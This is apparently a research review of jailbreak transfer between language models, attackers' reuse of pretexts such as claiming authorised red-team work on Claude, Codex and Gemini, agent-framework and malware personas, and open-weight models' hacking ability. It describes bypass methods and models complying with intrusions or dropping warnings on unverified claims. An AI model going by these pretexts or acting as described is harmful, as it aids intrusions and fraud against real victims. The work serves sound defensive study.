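f(x) = w·φ(x)

A second model stores the same information in rotated form, Q⁻¹φ(x), and its weights, Qᵀw, cancel the rotation. The two models give identical outputs for every input, so any attack that changes x affects both equally. An attack that adds a vector δ to the representation changes the first model's output by w·δ and the second's by w·Qδ. Suppose the rotation is random and the representation has H numbers. The average size of the second model's response to the attack that works best on the first is then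 about √(2/(πH)) times the first model's response. For H = 4,096, that is about 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to help the second model as to harm it.

Real models differ by more than a rotation, so the researchers also ran experiments. In language models, they attacked the representation by feeding in computed vectors instead of words. These attacks jailbroke the model they were made for, with varying success, but almost always failed on others. The attacks did transfer easily among 13 versions of a single Llama model, which the researchers made by training it further on three datasets. The average cosine similarity, which measures whether two models' representations point the same way, was above 0.9 between any two of these versions and below 0.05 between independently developed models.

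The kind of vision-language model the researchers studied receives images through an adapter, which converts each picture into vectors for the language model. Each adapter does this differently, so an image computed as an attack acts like an attack on the model's representation. Text suffixes made on two of these models worked on up to 100% of requests to some of the others, and on none to the rest. An attack also transferred when the researchers skipped the adapter and computed it on the vectors that the adapter normally produces. Cui and colleagues later reported strong image transfer, which would fit this account only if their models processed images in similar ways.

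### Where the explanations agree and compete

Angell and colleagues attribute transfer to similar representations, while Gupta and colleagues find that text attacks transfer even between models whose representations have almost no cosine similarity. The findings conflict mostly because the two papers measure similarity differently. Angell's measure compares which prompts are neighbours in each model. Rotating a model's representations leaves that score unchanged but can reduce cosine similarity to zero. Two models can therefore group prompts similarly but store that information in incompatible ways, which is why Gupta's vectors don't transfer between them.

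Two studies disagree about the cause. Gupta and colleagues argue that text jailbreaks transfer because models trained on similar data learn to respond to inputs in similar ways, regardless of how they represent those inputs. Angell and colleagues argue that the weakness lies in the representations the models share. An experiment on models that behave alike but group prompts differently could distinguish between these explanations, but neither study includes one.

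All of this work suggests that closely related models share the most weaknesses. *One Leak Away* (2025) supports this for models adapted from the same original. Its method used only the original Llama 2 7B's representations to predict, with about 75% accuracy, whether a jailbreak would work on an adapted version that the predictor had not been trained on.

Similarity between models can't fully explain transfer, because similarity is the same in both directions and transfer isn't. Llama's suffixes worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama, as one would expect if Llama had the stronger refusals. A listener at Angell's talk also objected that a model just before refusal training and the same model just after it would represent harmless prompts almost identically, yet only the second would refuse harmful requests. Angell agreed that someone could construct such a case, but replied that this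 made it all the more striking to find a correlation using harmless prompts alone. That is a fair defence of the correlation, but while similarity can help identify which jailbreaks are worth trying on a target, their success also depends heavily on the target's refusal training.

### Do models trained on Claude's answers share its weaknesses?

Several Chinese developers have trained models on the answers of American ones, and many of the resulting models have open weights. If this training, called distillation, makes models alike, an attacker might download one of the open models and use it as a stand-in for the closed model it learned from.

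Anthropic reports that other companies have distilled Claude without permission on a far larger scale than Angell and colleagues, who used 52,000 answers. It attributes over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, and says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It attributes over 23 million exchanges in the same months to Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and smaller numbers to DeepSeek, Z.AI and Xiaomi. Anthropic competes with these companies, and both the counts and the attributions are its own, though it says it is highly confident in them.

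No one has tested whether this makes jailbreaks carry over between Claude and these models. Anthropic doesn't report trying it, and Angell and colleagues didn't use Claude or any of these newer Qwen or Kimi models. Their experiment is still relevant because they measured transfer from the student to the teacher, as when someone practises on Kimi in order to attack Claude.

The effect may be weaker in practice. The students in the experiment learned from one teacher and were tested immediately afterwards, whereas a commercial developer combines many sources of data and adds its own safety training. According to Anthropic, Z.AI also drew on another American company's leading model. There may also be a limit to how similar distillation can make two models. When Angell and colleagues distilled one Llama model into another, their similarity hardly changed, presumably because they were already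 close. Distillation may likewise have less effect between models trained on much of the same internet text.

The claim in the opposite direction is that a student inherits its teacher's weaknesses, so jailbreaks that work on Claude would also work on Kimi. The only direct evidence on this in Angell's work concerns a strength. Qwen2.5 7B was very vulnerable to one persona jailbreak that Llama 3.1 8B resisted, but began to refuse it after distillation from Llama. Angell presented this as a single interesting example, and could not say whether the resistance came from Llama or was a side effect of the extra training. The resistance also depended on including refusals in the training mix, without which the student's safeguards broke down.

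Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards do not pass to models distilled from it without permission. If so, a jailbreak that works on both Claude and a distilled model may not be evidence of a shared weakness, since the distilled model might have answered the same request without the jailbreak. Attackers also learn little about what would work on Claude by testing jailbreaks on a model that rarely refuses, because almost any prompt works on it.

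A proper test of whether distillation helps jailbreaks carry over would compare two versions of the same model, one trained with Claude's answers and one without. Researchers would develop jailbreaks on each version and try them on Claude and on an unrelated closed model. If jailbreaks from the Claude-trained version worked better on Claude than those from the other version, but no better on the unrelated model, distillation would be the likely cause. Outsiders rarely have both versions, so the model's developers are best placed to run this test.

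### Which bypasses should spread

If these explanations are right, jailbreaks written in ordinary language should carry over most widely, especially personas and plausible pretexts that already work on a well-defended model. Almost any jailbreak should carry over between adapted versions of one open-weight model, except to versions whose makers have strengthened refusals. Computed suffixes should work best against weakly defended targets, and computed images should mostly work only on the model they were made for and its close relatives. Ciphers are harder to predict. If they fail today because the second model can't decode them, they could carry over more easily as models get better at decoding, unless refusal training keeps up.

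Models may also become more alike. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that models trained on different data and for different purposes converge on similar representations. Angell and colleagues found a tighter relationship among larger models, which fits this hypothesis, and Gupta and colleagues warn that with enough convergence even attacks on representations could transfer. However, convergence was far from complete in the models tested, and neighbour scores above 0.5 were rare. None of Angell's 20 models had more than 70 billion parameters or used the mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model processes each token.

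Developers can also train very different refusals into models that otherwise resemble each other, so models with similar representations may not be equally vulnerable. Similarity can also help defenders. Helm and colleagues tuned protective instructions for one model and applied them to others. The instructions worked better when they had been tuned for the model with the most similar answers than when they had been tuned for one from the same provider. Instructions tuned on three well-chosen models were enough to cover the 82 models.

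## Do attackers reuse the same bypass on several models?

Evidence that criminals and spies reuse jailbreaks must come from records of one attacker using two models, and these rarely become public. The public records show attackers telling many models the same few cover stories, and occasionally one attacker using the same approach on products from different companies. Proof that someone copied a distinctive jailbreak word for word from one company's model to another's is much harder to find.

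### What each investigator can see

An AI company sees only what happens on its own service. But Anthropic says it shares intelligence with industry partners where appropriate, so companies may have privately matched cases across their services. Anthropic also describes the cases it publishes as notable and novel rather than typical, so nobody can tell from them how common a practice is.

Outsiders struggle to check a company's report of how its models were misused. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a group that manipulated Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to attack roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. According to Check Point Research, only Anthropic's monitoring had detected the campaign. Independent researchers disputed the report because it lacked technical indicators,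 such as network addresses, that would have let them look for the same attackers.

Security firms sometimes find a server that an attacker has left open or used without the owner's knowledge. Coding agents store logs on the computer where they run, so one such server can hold an attacker's conversations with several companies' models. These logs are the best evidence of reuse that anyone outside the AI companies is likely to get, but finding them depends on the attacker making a mistake. Check Point says every operation in its March–April 2026 digest was discovered through such a mistake or through an AI provider's monitoring. Careful attackers are probably underrepresented in this evidence, and they may also be the ones who test jailbreaks methodically.

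The discussions and advertisements that researchers see on criminal forums can show that someone is selling a jailbreak, but not that it works or that a buyer has tried it on two models. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes threads where members trade prompt templates and discuss role-play, multi-stage prompts and other ways to bypass safeguards. Since January 2026, Sophos has also seen more offers to hire or partner with people who can put AI to criminal use. It has not validated many of the claims in these posts.

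It can even be hard to tell which model an attacker used. In June 2026, researchers at the security company Hunt.io found an exposed server with files from attacks on government systems in Afghanistan, Thailand and Taiwan. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the Claude Code software ran commands and kept track of sessions, while a DeepSeek model did the reasoning about how to attack. Someone counting product names might mistakenly record this as misuse of two companies' models. The researchers don't describe a jailbreak of either company's model.

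Resellers can mislead customers about which model a jailbreak works on. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to "Claude" but secretly sent its customers' prompts to a different model. A customer whose jailbreak worked there could have recommended it for Claude without ever having tested it on Claude.

### Many attackers claim to be security testers

Companies pay penetration testers, or "red teams", to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. These testers ask AI models for much the same help as criminals do, so pretending to be a tester is an obvious tactic for a criminal.

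Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes attackers who often give Gemini the role of a security expert. One group, which Google calls UNC2814, used this kind of invented scenario while looking for flaws in router software and a file-transfer protocol. The February 2026 edition describes similar behaviour by APT31, a China-based group that posed as a security researcher and had Gemini analyse ways of attacking specific targets in the United States.

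A group called Slime22 told Claude Code a similar story. After breaking into a Taiwanese technology firm, the group posed as cybersecurity engineers to get past the model's safeguards. CybersecAsia's *Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled cyberattacks using inexpensive open-source AI* (2026) describes the case in its summary of research by the security firm TeamT5 on Chinese state-linked hackers.

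These cases show that attackers have used the same pretext on Gemini and Claude, but not that one group copied another or that any group took a jailbreak from one model to the other. A hacker can think of posing as a security engineer on their own, so the pretext would turn up on both models even if nobody shared a jailbreak. An unusual phrase or spelling mistake that appeared in both companies' logs would be much better evidence of copying.

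Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* covers more products. Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence arm, collected logs that attackers had left on machines running Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that these attackers worked mostly with closed models. Some claimed to own the systems they were targeting, or presented the work as a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. Others split a job into harmless-looking pieces. Talos found no elaborate encoding or other sophisticated tricks. It says the weakness of the safeguards was not specific to one model or platform.

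In one set of logs, a man was sending bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The model generated a warning that the recipients had never signed up for his site and that the messages came close to phishing. He replied, without evidence, that they were former users. The model then treated the claim as true, dropped the warning, and supplied its own innocent explanation for file names that suggested the data came from other companies. Talos found complaints from 2009 to 2011 that the same site had taken people's address books and sent invitations to their contacts.

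The Talos logs are good evidence that unverified claims of permission work on several companies' products. They are weaker evidence of reuse, because most cases involve different people using different tools. The logs also don't give a success rate, and these claims sometimes failed. When an apparent novice asked for help testing a company's systems, one model required proof of authorisation. Another eventually resisted a man building a tool to flood websites with traffic, but only after writing the basic version.

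After a refusal, an attacker can also try the same tool again. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* describes hackers who told Cursor, a coding tool, that they were running a legitimate security test. When it refused, they restarted the conversation and repeated the claim. As long as this works, attackers have little need to try their jailbreak on another company's model.

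### One hacker, Claude and Codex

The clearest record of one person using two companies' models comes from a server that a hacker had broken into and was using to launch further attacks. The server's owner copied the hacker's working directory before cleaning the machine and gave the copy to OALABS, a small security research group. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and Codex, including the hacker's prompts, the models' reasoning and any policy violations the software had recorded. The files documented break-ins at at least 14 companies.

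OALABS reports that the hacker presented all of his requests as part of an authorised red-team exercise. The software recorded nine policy violations for Claude Opus 4.5 and one for GPT-5.2-Codex. After a block, he toned down the wording and stressed the supposed authorisation more. This got him past most of the blocks, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). Most blocks came when he asked how to make money from stolen data, which both models often recognised was not part of a real security test. He eventually got suggestions anyway, including extortion and selling access to the victims' systems. The logs don't show whether he made any money.

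The two counts can't show which model was stricter, because the hacker used Codex much less than Claude. They may also omit refusals that a model gave in an ordinary reply. HEAL Security's *Hackers Using Claude and OpenAI’s Codex for Exploitation, and Data Exfiltration Activities*, a repost of a news article about the case, says Codex refused direct hacking tasks more often than Claude did, especially those involving live targets.

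The hacker used the same cover story on two companies' models, Codex and Claude. HEAL Security says he described his questions to Codex about the criminal market for stolen access as cybersecurity research. OALABS found the same description in a Claude session where he asked how much ransom the stolen information might bring. This counts as reuse if a cover story counts as a jailbreak.

This case still differs from a laboratory transfer test because the hacker gave the two models different work. Claude did almost all of the hacking, while Codex mostly researched criminal markets and checked suspicious activity on his own machines. The published accounts don't establish that he found the pretext worked on one model and then took it to the other, and he may just have talked to any AI that way.

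There is better evidence that the framing made a difference, because some requests that were blocked on a real service succeeded after rewording. This isn't conclusive, since some of them might have gone through on a second try without rewording.

Another hacker used two companies' models without any sign of reusing a jailbreak. Between December 2025 and February 2026, this person used Claude Code to break into nine Mexican government agencies and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse the stolen data. GPT-4.1's output helped the attacker decide what to ask Claude to do next. Check Point reports that investigators recovered 1,088 of the attacker's prompts, which led Claude to run 5,317 commands.

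VentureBeat reports that the attacker used the familiar pretext of being a penetration tester on a bug bounty, but that Claude refused this time, pointing out that a legitimate tester has no need to hide their tracks. The attacker then stopped arguing and supplied a detailed playbook. According to Check Point, the playbook went into standing instructions that persisted across sessions, so the attacker did not have to repeat the jailbreak. In Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), an Anthropic representative says that the hacker kept probing until a jailbreak succeeded, and that Claude still refused some requests afterwards.

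Check Point mentions no jailbreak of GPT-4.1, and the attacker may not have needed one, because sorting through server data looks like ordinary office work if the model isn't told where the data came from. Attackers can use several companies' models by giving each one tasks it won't refuse, so an investigator who finds two models on a server shouldn't assume that the same bypass worked on both.

### The same scam on five chatbots

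One campaign in Google's February report left public evidence. Its operators got chatbots to write realistic instructions for fixing a common computer problem, with a malicious command as part of the fix. They published the conversations through the chatbots' own sharing features and bought ads to bring people to them. Anyone who followed the instructions on a Mac installed a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

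Google Threat Intelligence Group says the same operators bypassed the safety guardrails of ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok in a campaign it first saw in early December 2025. The attack depended on public links, so Google could see what had happened on its competitors' services without access to their logs.

This is the strongest evidence that one group of attackers has repeated a method on several companies' products. It is less certain that the method was a jailbreak. If the attackers openly asked for instructions that would infect a victim, the chatbots should have refused. If they asked for help with a full disk and supplied a command whose purpose wasn't obvious, they deceived the chatbots about the facts and may not have had to overcome a refusal. Google doesn't say whether the operators used the same wording on all five services.

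### Bypasses built into criminal products

A criminal can also build a jailbreak into software, so that its users don't have to write one or even know it is there. Copying the software then spreads the jailbreak, but usually to more users of the same model rather than to more models.

EvilTokens, a phishing service that Check Point describes, uses its jailbreak on two models. After tricking someone into giving up access to their email account, the service sends up to 5,000 of the victim's messages to Llama 3.1 8B, which extracts account numbers, payment deadlines and the names of managers. Llama 3.3 70B then drafts fraudulent emails in the victim's style. The service gives both models the role of an authorised security tester, with a more senior title for the second. It adds these roles to every customer's session automatically.

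But both are open-weight models from Meta, and the service runs them through the same hosting company, Groq. Jailbreaks should carry over easily between models this closely related, and Llama might have answered some of the requests without one. The operators also use OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, but only to translate stolen emails, which looks innocent to a provider. They seem to have kept the riskiest work away from OpenAI's monitoring instead of trying the same persona there. EvilTokens is therefore evidence of reuse within one family of open-weight models, and mild evidence that its makers didn't trust their jailbreak to work on a closed model.

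The bypass in PROMPTSPY could be used on a second model, but nobody has reported that. PROMPTSPY is Android malware first identified by the security company ESET. It sends Gemini a description of what is on the victim's screen, and Gemini works out where to tap or swipe. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the built-in prompt gives Gemini a harmless persona to get past its safety filters. Every infected phone can send the same persona, but the version Google describes sends it only to one small Gemini model. The operators can remotely replace a blocked Gemini key, which helps them keep using Gemini but isn't evidence that they use other models. The persona may not have been necessary, because asking where a button is on a screen isn't obviously harmful.

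Another piece of malware, HONESTCUE, works without a jailbreak. It requests short pieces of code from Gemini and uses them to download and run more malware. Google thinks the prompts are unlikely to look malicious to anyone who doesn't know what the code is for. Such a prompt should be easy to reuse on another company's model, where it would also leave no trace of a bypass.

The sellers of Xanthorox, an underground service, advertised it as a custom AI that ran on their own servers and could write malware and phishing campaigns. Google found that it actually used commercial AI products from more than one company, including Gemini. Google shut down the accounts and projects it had identified. It also says that services of this type rely on jailbroken commercial models, but doesn't report whether Xanthorox used the same jailbreak on each model. An operator with several models could instead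 send each request to whichever one was likely to answer.

Many supposedly new criminal AIs may be old models under new names. Google says attackers struggle to build their own models and rely on mature commercial ones. Someone counting advertisements could therefore mistake one jailbroken Gemini account for several independent criminal models. Sophos gives the example of Apex AI, which its seller advertised in April 2026 for card fraud, hacking and malware. Sophos has not validated what Apex AI can do, so it is unconfirmed that a bypass was used on even one model.

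Agent frameworks make reuse easy because they store the attacker's instructions outside the model. Talos describes a Spanish-speaking hacker who used the OpenClaw framework to build an agent with the identity of a criminal penetration tester, including its own memory and standing instructions. When the first model resisted, he switched to an uncensored one, which did the work. The new model presumably received the same identity, but an uncensored model would have complied without it. The case is therefore better evidence of attackers switching models than of the persona's value.

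Hephaestus, another system in the Talos report, divides an attack among more than a dozen specialised agents so that none has the whole plan. Its makers also worded their instructions neutrally. Talos found little or no sign that any model objected. This design would be harder to block than a known piece of text, and it could work on any model that judges each request separately, but Talos doesn't report comparing different companies' models.

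Attackers also share add-ons for these frameworks, though an add-on for hacking may not contain a jailbreak. Google saw attackers experimenting with an add-on for Claude Code that holds more than 85,000 old vulnerability reports. The reports give the model examples of how experts find flaws, which makes its help more useful. A "hacking pack" for an AI agent offered on a forum could contain jailbreaks, technical knowledge like this, or both.

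### Public warnings about several companies at once

Researchers have sometimes reported a jailbreak to many companies at once. In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which handles reports of software flaws, published a notice about two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The notice said various affected companies had changed their services to prevent them. The notice is good evidence that one technique could get past several companies' safeguards at the time, but it doesn't show that attackers reused one, because researchers had found and reported the jailbreaks.

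Other, similar warnings concern software flaws rather than jailbreaks. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Elad Meged, a researcher at Novee Security, found the same type of flaw in the coding agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and used it to steal credentials from the companies' own code repositories. The flaw lay in how the agents' software decided what to trust, and an attacker could exploit it without persuading a model to answer a harmful request.

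Criminals do repeat a successful attack on several AI companies when they expect to profit. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking attacker who hid instructions in material that an AI vendor's automated testing system would read. The system followed the instructions and revealed its keys to several AI services. The attacker then used similar techniques against about 30 AI companies in four days, with small changes for each. The attacker wanted to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to reach it failed. This was an attempt to steal from the companies' systems, not a jailbreak, but it shows that an attacker can try one idea on dozens of AI companies within days.

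### Attackers have had little need for anything better

Google's May report sounds more reassuring than the Talos logs. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that in early 2026 attackers had not achieved "breakthrough capabilities" against the core security logic of frontier models, and were attacking the software around the models instead. Its February report describes a China-based group called UNC795 that used Gemini several days a week for coding and research. When the group tried to build tools that broke Google's rules, Gemini did not comply.

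Google is judging its own product among others, and its statement comes from a discussion of attacks on AI software that doesn't define "core security logic". But Google and Talos can both be right. A hacker who gets a working exploit by falsely claiming to own the target has made no technical breakthrough. The model has accepted a claim that it couldn't check and that thousands of security workers make truthfully every day. The OALABS researchers doubt that even people can reliably tell the false claims from the true ones.

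This may also explain why the attacks researchers study most are missing from the logs Talos recovered. An attacker has no reason to compute a suffix on a downloaded model and use it on a closed one when a plausible sentence about authorisation will work. However, the evidence comes mostly from models with weaker protection against hacking than the newest ones. OALABS says its hacker used models at least one generation behind the frontier, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable and Mythos models, which it says have safeguards that greatly limit harmful cyber tasks. If simple pretexts stop working on the models attackers want most, carefully made jailbreaks will become more useful, and so will the ability to reuse them on several companies' models.

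## What does an open-weight model offer an attacker whom a closed model has refused?

An attacker whose cover story stops working on a closed model can look for a better jailbreak or a model with weaker safeguards. Open-weight models tend to refuse less and cost less, and someone who runs a downloaded copy has no account for an AI company to close. But the best open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed ones at hacking, and running one privately takes hardware that few individuals own.

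### Why nobody can patch or recall a downloaded copy

A developer can't monitor, patch or withdraw downloaded weights. When it learns of a new jailbreak, it can only publish a better version, which an attacker has no reason to switch to.

The download includes the refusal training, but not as a separate part that the developer could lock. Training a model to refuse adjusts the same numbers that store its knowledge of grammar and programming. Anyone who can edit those numbers can retrain the model to comply. This takes far less work than building the model did, because the model already has the ability and the retraining only has to stop the refusals.

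Z.AI's GLM-5.3 shows how much protection an attacker avoids by downloading an open-weight model. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.AI trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. The downloaded model retains that training but doesn't include the screening and monitoring systems.

### Who publishes the strongest open weights

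Chinese companies released most of the leading open-weight models of 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rates GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. Moonshot released Kimi K3, a much larger model, in July, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that independent testing put GLM-5.3 on par with the top open-weight models. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro, after filtering cyberattack material out of the model's training data. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is weaker at hacking than GLM-5.2 but much cheaper.

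These companies know that attackers may use their models. Z.AI delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic had given only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Z.AI defended publishing its weights, replying that small security teams and people who write open-source software need advanced defensive tools too, and that a few closed-model companies shouldn't control them.

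The licences of open-weight models are permissive. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's licence lets people use, modify and redistribute the model, though large businesses that sell access to it need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Criminals would ignore a licence, so permissive terms matter more because they let legitimate companies host the model. Each host is another place where someone banned elsewhere can open an account.

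### Four to seven months behind

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports how many months open-weight models trail closed models in hacking ability. The institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which were probably the leading open-weight models when they came out, and looked for the earlier closed models that performed equally well.

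The evaluation included 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, breaking weak cryptography, and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI graded the tasks by the experience a person would need. A technical person with little knowledge of security could do 18 of them, while 25 needed one to three years' experience in the field, 19 needed three to ten years, and eight needed more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task.

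GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models for hacking from four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also had the models attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attacker starts with a foothold and must complete 32 steps to reach the end, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for 11 steps but then made little further progress, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and had not been among the best closed models for hacking.

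AISI puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. CAISI used different tests and also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to Opus 4.6's, which makes the lower end of the 4-to-7-month range more credible.

In July, the newest closed models were much better at hacking than GLM-5.2, so an attacker who had to settle for that open-weight model would have given up a lot of capability. A gap in months doesn't show the size of this difference, because it gives only the age of the closed model that an open-weight model can match. On the simulated network, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to finishing, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI had seen some of its largest jumps in hacking ability that April, from Mythos Preview and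 GPT-5.5, and it cautions that it can't predict from its results whether open-weight models will make the same jumps.

The attacker would also have paid less to use an open-weight model. At the makers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in each pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro $0.28. These costs are estimates, because AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers.

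An attacker could make about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run. That is a large advantage for work V4-Pro does reliably, and low prices may help explain why DeepSeek models have appeared in real attacks. For harder work, the lower price may not help at all, because every run could stall at the same step.

Refusals hardly affected the tests. V4-Pro occasionally declined a short task, usually one involving reverse engineering, but AISI got past this by resending the request a few times.

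AISI didn't tune its setup to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it has probably underestimated them slightly. But its test network had no defenders or security software, and models lost nothing by setting off alarms, so any model that succeeded there might still fail against a well-defended company. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer networks than short tasks to test on. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

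### Later models went further

Kimi K3 came out within weeks of these results. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows a clear improvement on GLM-5.2. On average, K3 reached step 17 of the same 32-step attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the best closed models did so in six and seven.

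K3's one success in ten attempts shows that it can carry out the attack, though its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone directs it and gives it a way in.

K3 was much further behind at turning a known software flaw into a working attack. ExploitBench tests this on 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, mostly for partial progress. K3 never achieved the most serious result, which is making the browser run any code the attacker chooses, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

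The testers switched off the external safeguards on the American models to measure what the models could do. The public versions have those safeguards on, so an attacker who signs up for an account doesn't get the model that reached step 28.5. K3's own safeguards were on, but they didn't stop it from attempting any of this work.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, has tracked the same trend with a set of attack scenarios based partly on real incidents. To complete one, a model has to choose a route, carry out steps that depend on one another and recover when something fails. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on these scenarios at the end of 2025. Closed models began to complete some of them in early 2026. GLM-5.2 completed none, and Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model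 to complete any.

In October 2026, Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 scenarios, the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the model used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, moved between machines and fixed its own scripts when they failed. It refused none of the 13 tasks, and Irregular had used the weights as Z.AI released them, with no further training to remove refusals.

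The count includes every scenario that GLM-5.3 completed at least once, so it doesn't show how often a single attempt would work. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment. The two assessments didn't use identical scenarios, but that alone can't explain such a large difference.

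Anthropic's comparison puts GLM-5.3 closer to the closed models. GLM-5.3 built working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 14%. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives the counts as 50 and 56 out of 410, a difference small enough to be chance. This is compatible with Irregular's results because Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, four months before GLM-5.3 came out. CAISI's parent agency estimates that GLM-5.3 trails the leading American systems by around four months, according to AsiaOne.

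When Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, code the model had memorised in training played some part in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A flaw found with the help of memory is just as useful to an attacker targeting popular open-source software. But memory doesn't help with a company's private code or code written after the model was trained, so tests on familiar software may overstate how useful the model is against those targets. Irregular had seen closed models use memorised code too.

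GLM-5.3 also kept reproducing memorised code after Irregular explicitly told it not to. This is mainly a concern for companies that deploy the model, but a criminal would have the same problem if an agent ignored an instruction to avoid detection on a victim's network.

### What the models still refuse

The belief that Chinese open-weight models refuse almost nothing goes back to early 2025. Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania used an automated jailbreaking method to test DeepSeek R1 on 50 requests from HarmBench, and R1 blocked none of them. Developers have since replaced R1 several times, and the results for newer models are more mixed.

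CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a set of 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them. It still refused most when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and its answers often contained less useful detail with a jailbreak than without one. CAISI then had GLM-5.2 work as an agent on ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building an attack but don't mention a criminal purpose, and the model never refused.

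GLM-5.2's refusals therefore seem to depend more on whether the request sounds malicious than on how dangerous the work is. The attackers in the logs from Talos and OALABS usually described their work as authorised testing, so GLM-5.2 would rarely have refused them. This also explains why one institute finds that the model refuses most malicious requests while others find that it hardly ever refuses to hack.

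Newer open-weight models don't necessarily refuse more firmly. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI and chose the tests, and a comparison based on attacks that fail on Claude favors Anthropic's models. But Irregular recorded no refusals from GLM-5.3 in 13 scenarios, which also suggests that its safeguards are weak.

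Safeguards on closed models can also fail badly. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

All these tests of open-weight models used versions with the refusal training intact. Anyone who hosts GLM-5.2 can remove its refusals, so CAISI treats its own figures as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

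### What a jailbreak costs in ability

Jailbreaking a closed model may make it less useful, because a model that has to decode a disguised request or follow pages of instructions can make mistakes in the task itself. Researchers call this loss the *jailbreak tax*. If the tax were high, a jailbroken closed model might be no better than an older model that answers without a jailbreak.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured the tax on five Claude models with 28 jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues work at Anthropic, and most of their jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards. They used five sets of multiple-choice questions, mainly on biology, and calculated the share of accuracy that a model lost:

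loss = (*a* − *a*ⱼ) / *a*

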